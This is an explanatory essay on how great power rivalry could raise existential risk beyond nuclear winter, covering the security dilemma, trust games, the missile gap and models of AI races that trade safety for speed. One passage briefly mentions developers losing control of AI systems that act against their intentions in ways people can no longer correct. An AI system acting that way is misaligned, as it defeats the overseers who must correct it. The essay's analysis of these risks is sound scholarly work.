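# How great power rivalry could raise existential risk through unsafe technology, compared with the risk from nuclear winter

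## The claim that rivalry adds to existential risk without a nuclear war

Great power rivalry is sustained competition between the world's strongest states for security or influence, whether or not they fight. The best-known way it could end humanity is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities darkens the sky, the planet cools and harvests fail. Scientists first described this mechanism in 1982 and 1983. But rivalry might also be dangerous without any nuclear explosion. States that distrust each other may build powerful technology carelessly, abandon arms control and stop cooperating against shared dangers, and any of this could make some other disaster more likely. This claim is newer than the one about nuclear winter and much harder to measure. For much of its history, people have asserted it in a sentence or two rather than argued for it.

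### What the terms mean

Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define an existential catastrophe as either premature human extinction or another irreversible outcome that is about as bad. Outcomes of the second kind include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a lock-in, in which one regime or set of values takes hold permanently and rules out most of what humanity could have become. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe within a stated period.

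A war or an accident would have to differ in kind from anything in the historical record to count as an existential catastrophe. Stephen Clare (posting as poppinfresh, 2022) points out in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* that the Second World War killed about 75 million people, some 3% of everyone alive, and that the two world wars are not noticeable on a graph of world population.

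A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them. There is no agreed list. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Brian Tse (2018) counts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as great powers, while Clare leaves out Britain and France and adds India. The United States, China and Russia are on both lists. Stefan Schubert noted in a comment on Clare's post that if most of the danger lies in future technology, today's nuclear arsenals are a poor guide to which states matter, and a smaller country able to develop that technology could belong on the list.

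Tension is a shared expectation that war may be near, while mistrust is a state's belief that its rival would probably exploit its restraint. A government can be confident that no war is coming this decade and still refuse to slow a weapons programme, because it expects the other side to use the pause to pull ahead. In *Great power conflict*, a later profile of the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare imagines a "tension metre" that would hit its maximum in the Second World War and read fairly low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. In his 2022 post, he had mentioned Security Council vetoes and military spending as possible measures of tension, then settled on his own estimate of the chance that war breaks out. That estimate suits a study of war, but it would not capture a decade in which two states race for a technology and neither expects to fight.

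The usual label for the subject is *great power conflict*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page of that name defines as a military confrontation. This leaves peacetime rivalry without a name of its own.

### Direct risks and risk factors

An asteroid could destroy humanity by itself. Mistrust between governments could not, so any case for worrying about it has to run through something else. The philosopher Toby Ord made this distinction precise in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and explained it in an interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. A direct risk is a threat that could itself end humanity or ruin its long-term potential. A risk factor is a condition that makes such threats larger. To find the size of a risk factor, Ord imagines pressing a button that removes it and asks how far total existential risk over the coming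 century would fall. If X is an existential catastrophe within the century and F is the factor, then:

contribution of F = P(X, with F as it is today) − P(X, with F removed)

Dividing that difference by today's total risk gives the attributable share, the fraction of the risk that would disappear. A world with no mistrust between great powers is hard to imagine, so it is more useful to compare today's world with one in which that mistrust is low.

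The subtraction measures very different things in the same unit. Ord thinks people who worry about extinction tend to recognise an asteroid researcher as a colleague but overlook someone trying to calm relations between China and America. Yet asteroid risk is far below 1% a century, and he guesses that great power war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk. The shares assigned to different factors need not add up to one. If an AI disaster can happen only when states are racing and nobody knows how to make the system safe, then either ending the race or solving the safety problem would remove the whole risk, so the subtraction counts that risk in full under both factors.

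Ord's button removes great power war, but he counts the Cold War as a "cold example" of such a war. He attributes the fall in risk to better international cooperation and less building of weapons, neither of which depends on anyone fighting. His figure for war therefore includes some of the risk from rivalry without fighting, and he doesn't separate the two in the interview.

Some of Ord's remarks on climate change also apply to rivalry. He is sceptical of scenarios in which two rare disasters coincide, since two independent one-in-a-hundred events have only a one-in-10,000 chance of both happening. He finds it more plausible that ordinary stress on governments could raise the biggest risks, such as those from AI or engineered pandemics, by roughly a tenth. Rivalry fits that pattern rather well because it is a standing condition that strains the governments that would have to manage those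 technologies. Ord also calls the concept of a risk factor dangerous, because almost any worthy cause can pass for one. It is much harder to show that mistrust makes the largest risks noticeably worse than to show that it makes some things worse.

### How the claim took shape

Tse gave his talk in London in 2018, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He compared great power conflict to tobacco, which kills through lung cancer and many other diseases, because such conflict could also lead to extinction by several routes. Besides the obvious route of nuclear winter, he described less obvious ones that came from failures of global coordination. He gave the example of advanced AI, where countries in conflict accept more risk in order to develop the technology first, and may give up safety research to do so.

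The talk offered little evidence on this point. Tse cited India, which developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. We can't learn much from this example about whether rivalry made the programme more careless than it would otherwise have been, and the trigger was a war rather than peacetime mistrust. In the discussion afterwards, the host suggested that many of these dangers would remain even if relations between great powers looked good on the surface. Tse agreed, and added that a powerful new technology could upset relations that had been friendly.

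The most compact version of the claim appeared in June 2020, when 80,000 Hours published a list, written by Arden Koehler, of problem areas beyond its usual priorities. The list includes great power conflict among the problems that might turn out to be most pressing. The entry warns that a large war could kill billions, then adds that "mistrust between major powers makes it harder for them to coordinate on arms control" or to ensure the safe use of new technologies. It gives no argument for this claim. The post describes its list as suggestions that the organisation had not yet investigated enough to judge.

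The comments beneath it took the idea further. One reader had remarked that any nuclear-armed state in a serious foreign entanglement puts the world in extreme danger. Another, who claimed no expertise, answered that the weapons were only part of the trouble and listed four ways in which great power war could damage the long-term future:

1. It could bring nuclear war, and through it nuclear winter.
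2. It could make the development of emerging technologies less safe, or leave states less willing and less able to cooperate on making it safe.
3. It could raise the chance of a robust totalitarian regime, much as a Nazi victory in the Second World War might have produced one that spread widely and lasted a long time.
4. It could violently disrupt current trends, which seem unusually good by historical standards, with various bad results that are hard to name in advance.

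The commenter thought all four were important and expected, with very low confidence, that nuclear winter and unsafe technology would matter most. The commenter therefore concluded that someone who had worried about great power conflict only because of nuclear winter should now worry more, including about conflicts very unlikely to involve nuclear weapons.

That inference is sound as far as it goes, because a second route to disaster adds to the total risk unless it merely overlaps with the first. But the ranking was explicitly a guess. The list also includes unsafe technology as an effect of war, although the sentence about mistrust that the commenter quoted in support describes a risk that can arise without war. A month later, Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), still listed "By how much do great power wars increase existential risk?" as an open question in *Crucial questions for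 longtermists*.

### Clare's three categories

Clare made the most systematic early attempt at an answer, after working for about a year and talking with some 20 experts. He sorted the possibilities by where war occurs in the sequence of events.

Tension between great powers worsens other risks even without a war. Hostile governments find it harder to cooperate against pandemics or to govern new technology. Fear of war also pushes them into large, risky investments in weapons, which someone may then use by accident.

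*War causes the catastrophe directly.* Nuclear weapons could do it, or something more destructive that nobody has yet invented.

*War leaves the world more vulnerable afterwards.* Humanity could survive a war but be too weakened to survive a second disaster. Clare also includes a victor's lock-in in this category. The later profile for 80,000 Hours gives a broader description, in which even a war on the scale of the Second World War could change international institutions and the balance of power at a time when both matter unusually much.

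The claim about rivalry depends on the first category, and Clare was unsure whether tension raises or lowers existential risk in this way. Tension raises the risk only if it makes cooperation harder and cooperation lowers risk, and either condition can fail. Countries that don't coordinate will try different policies, which protects the world against everyone making the same mistake. Clare suggests that Covid-19 could have gone worse if every country had adopted a policy like America's. Frightened states also invest in defences, and a defence built against attack may also stop an accident. He judged the balance too uncertain to model, so he left this category out of his calculations.

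The omission is easy to miss because nearly all the risk in Clare's model still comes from future technology. That part of the model concerns new weapons and what happens if someone deploys them, and one branch assumes that no great power war occurs. It therefore covers the peacetime danger from new weapons, but not the danger from lost cooperation or from civilian technology that a race has made less safe. Clare observes that his total is close to Ord's. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ord expected less risk in a world without great power war mainly due to better cooperation, which Clare's model leaves out. Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, and he accepted their complaint that it missed some of the dynamics of a complex question. He added that it explained little about how a tense world differs from a calm one.

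### The two pathways

Together, these sources suggest that rivalry could raise existential risk from technology by creating mistrust. A report from Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give effectively, describes the early steps. As states compete over technology, each tries to out-arm the others, grows deeply suspicious of what they are planning and sets up agencies that work in secret. This mistrust can then do harm in three ways.

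Rivalry can reduce safety in a technology race, where taking time for precautions may mean losing the lead. A government that would willingly test for another year if its rival did the same skips the extra testing because it expects its rival to skip it too.

Rivalry can make arms control fail. An agreement to limit a weapon is worth little to a state that expects the other side to cheat and cannot reliably check. Both states may then build the weapon, even though each would have preferred that neither had it.

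Rivalry can also end cooperation on dangers that threaten both sides, including ones unrelated to their dispute. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan. A dispute could similarly stop rivals from sharing a warning about a disease outbreak or a method for making AI safer.

The claim is most often about AI and engineered pathogens, because Ord and others rank them among the largest existential risks, and even a modest proportional increase in a large risk adds a lot. Both also promise a state some advantage over its rivals while endangering people beyond its borders. A pathogen can escape and spread, and developers can lose control of AI systems, meaning that the systems act against the developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct.

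The direct pathway is simpler. Great power war leads to nuclear war, then nuclear winter, then existential catastrophe, and if any of these events fails to happen, the sequence stops. The steps are clearly defined, though people can disagree about their probabilities. On the technology pathway, the early links are matters of degree. Mistrust may be somewhat higher, testing somewhat shorter, or a treaty somewhat weaker, and the final disaster could have happened anyway. After an AI catastrophe, it might be impossible to say whether rivalry had caused it. Analysts therefore have to estimate how much less likely the catastrophe would have been if the great powers had trusted each other more.

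The two pathways are also connected. A war fought without nuclear weapons could speed up a technology race, and the collapse of a nuclear treaty adds to the direct risk from war rather than the risk from unsafe technology. 80,000 Hours notes that the belief that AI will give one side an advantage can also worsen the tension that started the race.

Companies compete as well as governments. Tse wrote in 2018 that states drove the development of nuclear and biological weapons, whereas private firms would play a significant role in AI. If companies racing for customers would skip the same tests, trust between Washington and Beijing would remove only a small part of the danger.

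## Why rival states distrust each other, and how much trust restraint requires

Rivalry can make technology less safe when a government skips a precaution or refuses a treaty because of what it expects its rival to do. Sometimes a government correctly expects the worst, but two governments can also distrust each other when neither wants a fight. Political scientists explain this mainly through the security dilemma, which depends on uncertainty about a rival's aims, and the commitment problem, which can arise even when each side knows the other's aims.

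### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without making anyone but burglars worse off. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet before the First World War, the British saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right, because they often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

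The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't know they are in it. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection to its weapons as a sign of guilt. At Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson responded to the idea that some country might feel threatened by quoting a biblical line: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, Soviet alarm about NATO could only be evidence of Soviet aggression.

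Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that relies on forts can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, because forts cannot be used to invade. When attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even a state content with the status quo will arm as an aggressor would. Europe before 1914 was close to this situation, at least in its leaders' view. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so a rival cannot tell whether a new one is meant for attack or defence. Missiles on submarines are less ambiguous because they are poor weapons against other submarines.

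Defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart in the technologies that dominate estimates of existential risk. Research on how a virus spreads produces knowledge useful for both vaccines and weapons. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help to repair or exploit them. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage over defence in either field, and Jervis's argument implies that this matters a good deal.

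### The commitment problem

Jervis also noted that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a friendly state may later turn hostile. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that trust can fail even if neither state turns hostile. He asked why rational states ever fight, since war harms both sides and they should always be able to find a deal that both prefer. One possible reason is that nobody can enforce the deal once the balance of power has shifted.

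To illustrate his model, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by 2, whoever wins. The declining state values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, so permanent possession is worth 10 to it.

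- If the declining state fights now, it expects 70% of 10, less the cost of 2, which comes to 5.
- If it waits, the rising state can at most give it the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year a war would bring the declining state only 30% of 10, less 2, which is 1. The rising state can therefore get away with leaving it 0.1 a year, worth 0.9 today. Waiting brings 1.9 at best.

So the declining state attacks, even though both states would do better with a permanent split that gave the declining state 0.6 a year. That split would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising state, which could expect less than 3 from a war this year. The rising state might gladly promise such a split, but both sides know it would have good reason to reopen the bargain next year.

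Fearon sees something like this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doesn't think this logic produced the war by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to help defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more.

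Powell (2006) later argued that Fearon's different commitment problems share one basic mechanism, a shift in power too large and too fast for concessions today to make up for it. A lead in a powerful technology could produce such a shift. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. Even without war, a state that is behind may refuse a pause because the leading state cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is further ahead. Better intelligence about the leading state's present intentions would not help much.

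### A trust game

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as a probability, so one can ask how much trust a state needs before it will show restraint. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version in which a benign state would rather answer restraint with restraint than exploit it, and a hostile state would rather exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's.

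Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a benign state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Then:

value of restraint = 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

value of racing = 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is the better choice when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or in other words when p is at least 50%.

Now suppose the technology looks decisive, so that holding back alone would be a disaster worth −4. Restraint is now worth 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, and it beats racing only when p is above 5/6, about 83%. The required level of trust has risen even though the rival is no more hostile than before. A state that is 80% sure its rival will hold back trusts that rival by any ordinary standard, yet it would hold back in the first case and race in the second.

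In general, the trust required is L / (L + G), where L is how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together, and G is how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. The table keeps the payoff from mutual restraint at 3 and varies the other payoffs.

| Situation | Racing alone | Racing together | Holding back alone | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
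| Holding back alone is ruinous | 2 | 1 | −4 | 83% |
| Racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint | 2.8 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Both of these changes | 2.8 | 1 | −4 | 96% |
| Holding back alone is ruinous, and so is much of the race | 2 | −2 | −4 | 67% |

A decisive technology may well make losing worse and winning alone more attractive, and then even 95% confidence is too little. Once racing alone is worth more than 3, no amount of trust is enough. In the last row, governments believe the race itself is dangerous to everyone, so they need less trust to stay out of it. Evidence of shared danger can therefore partly substitute for friendship.

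The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Jervis describes opponents of a crash programme who thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

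Fearon raises a fair objection to explanations of this kind. If two states both prefer mutual restraint and their only problem is coordination, they should be able to solve it by talking. The objection doesn't apply to Kydd's game, because a hostile state would make the same reassuring remarks as a benign one. Believing that the rival is benign isn't enough either, since a benign rival may race out of fear. A state that is 90% sure its rival is benign, and needs p to be 83%, must also be about 93% sure that a benign rival would trust it enough to hold back.

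### The missile gap

Governments have to estimate p, often from poor evidence, and in the late 1950s American intelligence badly misread the evidence on Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. The CIA (1975) later traced the "missile gap" controversy to the special estimate that followed, *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957). In it, analysts judged that Soviet ICBM work had an extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" programme. They expected Moscow to seek a "substantial" force, which they arbitrarily defined as 500 missiles, as fast as it could.

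By 1960 they thought the programme looked "orderly" instead, though in a *National Intelligence Estimate* which the State Department has since published they admitted serious gaps in what they knew about production and deployment. Forecasts made that year of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers appear in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961):

| Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
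|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force's figure for 1961 was four times the Army and Navy's, perhaps partly because the Air Force would operate the bombers and land-based missiles in any American response.

Based on new information, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which it called a "sharp downward revision". Even that was probably too high. An October 1963 estimate, also in the State Department's published records, puts the whole deployment of the first-generation Soviet ICBM at four launchers, all at one complex.

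John F. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap in 1960 and, as Gresham recounts, then had to deal with the belief that the United States was behind. His administration sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in early 1961, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That false belief explains the early hurry better than the size of the final force, because the administration kept building after September 1961, when it knew the United States was not behind.

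The Soviet Union then began a major missile buildup. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasters in the 1960s failed to foresee what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed US missile deployments. By October 1972, the American estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers was 1,527. The size of the American force in the mid-1960s gave Soviet planners little reason to hold back, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, so the United States was only partly responsible for creating the threat it had imagined.

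According to the CIA's retrospective, the cause was an information gap, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in 1961. Fearon's work suggests why the Soviet side didn't close it sooner. States know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they often gain by misrepresenting that strength. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of missiles he did not have, since a rival that overestimates you may concede more in negotiations.

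### Costly signals

Promises are easy for honest and dishonest states alike, so they should not change p very much. An action can change p if a hostile state would lose too much by copying it. In Kydd's model, two states play the trust game twice, and the stakes in the opening round can be smaller or larger than in the main one. If the opening stakes are tiny, a hostile state cooperates so that it can cheat later, and its cooperation is weak evidence that it is benign. If they are huge, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. At some level in between, benign states cooperate and hostile ones cheat immediately, so each side learns whether the other is hostile.

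With the starting payoffs above, and a hostile type that gets 3 for racing alone and 2 for mutual restraint, it is possible to work out where this middle range lies. Let t be the initial probability that the rival is benign, and α the size of the opening stakes relative to the main ones. For t below one half:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

When t is one third, reassurance works with any opening stakes between two thirds of the main stakes and twice the main stakes. When t is one tenth, the opening stakes must be between 20% and 25% of the main ones. If a state that holds back alone gets −4 instead of 0, the range shrinks to about 18% to 22%, even when t is one third. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. Some workable range does always exist, but it becomes very easy to miss, especially for a technology that both sides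 think decisive.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums in the same proportions as the starting payoffs. The maximum payment was a dollar in the main round and ranged from 20 cents to two dollars in the opening round. As predicted, opening cooperation was a more reliable sign of a benign player when the stakes were higher, and pairs of benign players cooperated most in the main round after middling stakes. Benign players made under 60% of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But benign pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, these pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even after middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar or two are a loose guide to governments, but low initial trust still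 limited cooperation in an experiment set up to favour it.

Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In the INF Treaty of 1987, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under inspection. Gorbachev then withdrew from Afghanistan, announced unilateral troop cuts at the United Nations in 1988 and, in 1989, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The stakes rose with these steps, much as they should under the model. Giving up Eastern Europe was the most convincing step, because no leader bent on expansion would have done it. Kydd argues that such steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers.

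The case fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. *The INF Treaty*, by Anderson and Nelson, credits American and NATO deterrence and diplomacy with getting Moscow to negotiate. The CIA's history describes an arms build-up that eventually destroyed the Soviet economy, and a state that can no longer afford to compete may make large concessions whatever its intentions. Gorbachev's concessions were also good evidence about Gorbachev himself but rather poor evidence about the Russian government thirty years later. In February 2019 the United States announced that it intended to leave the INF Treaty unless Russia dismantled a missile that violated it.

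### When mistrust is accurate

Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst. Yoder and Haynes reply that a rational state cannot ignore a signal that hostile states rarely send, though they concede that the theory may describe how people behave. Even if that doctrine is wrong in general, some rivals do intend to exploit restraint. Jervis gives the example of British leaders who thought that needless hostility had helped to cause the First World War, and so treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a leader like that, but Hitler's aims were not limited. Kydd thinks the traditional account of the early Cold War, with a fairly trusting United States and a possibly expansionist Soviet Union, is closer to the truth than the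 account of two frightened states that misread each other.

Against a rival that will certainly race, restraint yields a payoff of 0 in the starting game and racing yields 1. Reassuring the cautious side would only make it easier to exploit. Lowering mistrust therefore reduces the attributable share of existential risk only if the rival is benign or becomes so. Talking a government out of an accurate belief that its rival will race might add to the danger.

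Agreement can be worthwhile even when rivals are right to distrust each other. In the game, even a hostile state gets 2 if both sides show restraint and only 1 if both race. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, counts an opportunity as missed when both sides would have preferred some available agreement to none, and by that standard hostile rivals can miss one too. They need an arrangement that works without trust. Jervis suggests inspection, where compliance can be verified, and splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The prospect of future dealings can then deter both from cheating.

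Building trust through small steps can fail, as Fearon shows with the example of two gunslingers. Each would prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No promise of future cooperation can restrain them, because the one who is cheated will not be alive to retaliate. A technology that gave its first owner a permanent advantage would put states in the same position. Small steps are of little use to rivals who believe they are building one, unless they can first make sure that they would survive falling behind.

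## How competition between states can reduce spending on safety

In the trust game, a government could only choose between restraint and racing. A government developing a dangerous technology can also stay in the race and decide how much time and money to spend on precautions. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice, mostly with advanced AI in mind, and their models explain how a government that dreads a disaster can rationally accept a high risk of one. The models give poor estimates of the size of the effect because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

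### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, so the other teams' precautions do not affect whether it is safe.

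A team values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even without hatred if the technology would leave the loser at the winner's mercy.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, their enmity is at its maximum, and one leads the other by Δ. The state that is behind gets nothing if the leader wins, so it prefers any chance of success, however small, to none.

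- If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ, the laggard can cut its own precautions far enough to finish first and still have some chance of success.
- If the leader chooses exactly Δ, the laggard cannot get ahead even with no precautions at all.

So the leader takes as many precautions as its lead, Δ, allows, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ. That chance is 90% with a lead of 0.1 and 20% with a lead of 0.8. A lead of 1 removes the danger because it equals the most a state could gain by dropping all its precautions.

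At lower enmity the laggard has something to lose by overtaking. Letting a leader with safety level s win is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard, while overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. The two are equal when

s = Δ / e

Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4, this lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

In this model of a race, each team correctly predicts what the other will do, and the danger comes from how bad it would be to lose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations to reduce enmity. In their model, that would work only if trust made a rival's victory easier to accept, since better information about the rival's plans would not be enough.

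In the model, rivalry also accounts for all of the risk. At e = 0 every team chooses complete safety, because nothing else in the model can make a team careless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: discounting of the future, a hazard that falls partly on others, and the contest itself. Friendlier relations would mainly reduce the pressure from the contest, so the share of the risk attributable to rivalry could be well below what the 2013 model implies.

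To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
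| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams increases the danger in every case. Adding more teams also increases it, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks. If skill matters enough, adding teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win.

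### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

The table's last column shows that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which is surprising because such knowledge might be expected to prevent exaggerated fears. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. When they are private, a disaster requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak, and this happens less often. Teams that don't know their own capability are the most careful, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Private information can be riskier than public information when both enmity and μ are low. For two teams with e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public.

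Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck. In the original the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, two states compete, and state 1's chance of winning depends on the difference between the scores, k₁ and k₂:

P(state 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is *decisiveness*, or how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10. When decisiveness is low, skimping on safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so both states stay careful. Risk generally rises with decisiveness.

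How decisive a race is also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. When progress is public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close abandon safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit only in very decisive races. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, after which private information is safer. This suggests more openness early in a field's development, when nobody knows what will work, than near the end.

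They illustrate the shift with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, secrecy and spending grew. They also attribute the American missile buildup after 1957 to the belief that the country was far behind, and the space race to public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. These two cases are less helpful for judging safety because they show only that states hurried, and a state can build more missiles without building them less safely.

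The state that loses the race can also do damage, for instance by running dangerous tests before it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the overall risk grows as more of it depends on the loser. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it spends less on them, and the loser is usually the more reckless of the two.

In these models, each state chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what it sees its rival do, which limits the result about information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

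If two firms are equally advanced and safety work has kept up with both, they do better by slowing to the speed of safety work than by racing once the effective yearly hazard exceeds the profit growth they give up. For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety work advances at 60% of the firms' top speed, slowing down gives up 4 percentage points of growth, so the break-even hazard is 4% a year. Even when the hazard is higher than that, the firms may still race because each expects the other to.

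In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break the pause. Fudenberg and Koh model companies but think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. This is consistent with the earlier results. Learning that a rival is close behind is dangerous if a state can only respond by speeding up, but a state willing to slow down benefits from seeing that its rival has done so.

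### When safer technology raises the risk

The 2013 model implies that a close race is the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a different conclusion by letting states wait. In its model, two states learn about a technology at random intervals, on a scale from 1 to 3. In each period they decide whether to deploy it and, if so, which version. The most advanced version a state can build is likely to work but carries the full risk of disaster, while the version one step below it is weaker and safer. At level 3 the state has mastered the technology and the risk disappears. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

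A state that is behind in the race gives up if it has little chance of winning or could tolerate losing. But if enmity is high and its crude version of the technology has a decent chance of working, it gambles on that version. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so in those conditions a tie is safer than a gap. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help laggards catch up, because in their model narrowing the gap sometimes raises the risk, while reducing enmity never does. *The IAEA Solution* describes another arrangement, in which the laggard agrees to leave one technology alone and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

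The draft's other main result concerns safety research. Making a dangerous version safer reduces the harm each time someone uses it, but may also persuade states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. In one of its examples enmity is 0.3, a version one step below the limit carries a 5% risk, and one state starts ahead. The total risk can be worked out for two cases:

- If a version at the limit carries a 22% risk, neither state deploys anything at first. Should the laggard catch up, both use the weaker version. The total chance of disaster is about 4%.
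- If safety research cuts that risk from 22% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version they can straight away. The total chance of disaster is about 17%.

Cutting the risk further, to just above 5%, would still leave the total slightly higher than it was before the research began. Cheaper or better safety therefore fails to reduce the total risk when the danger had deterred states from deploying the technology, and the improvement is large enough that they now deploy it but too small to make it safe. This happens less often when enmity is high, because states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

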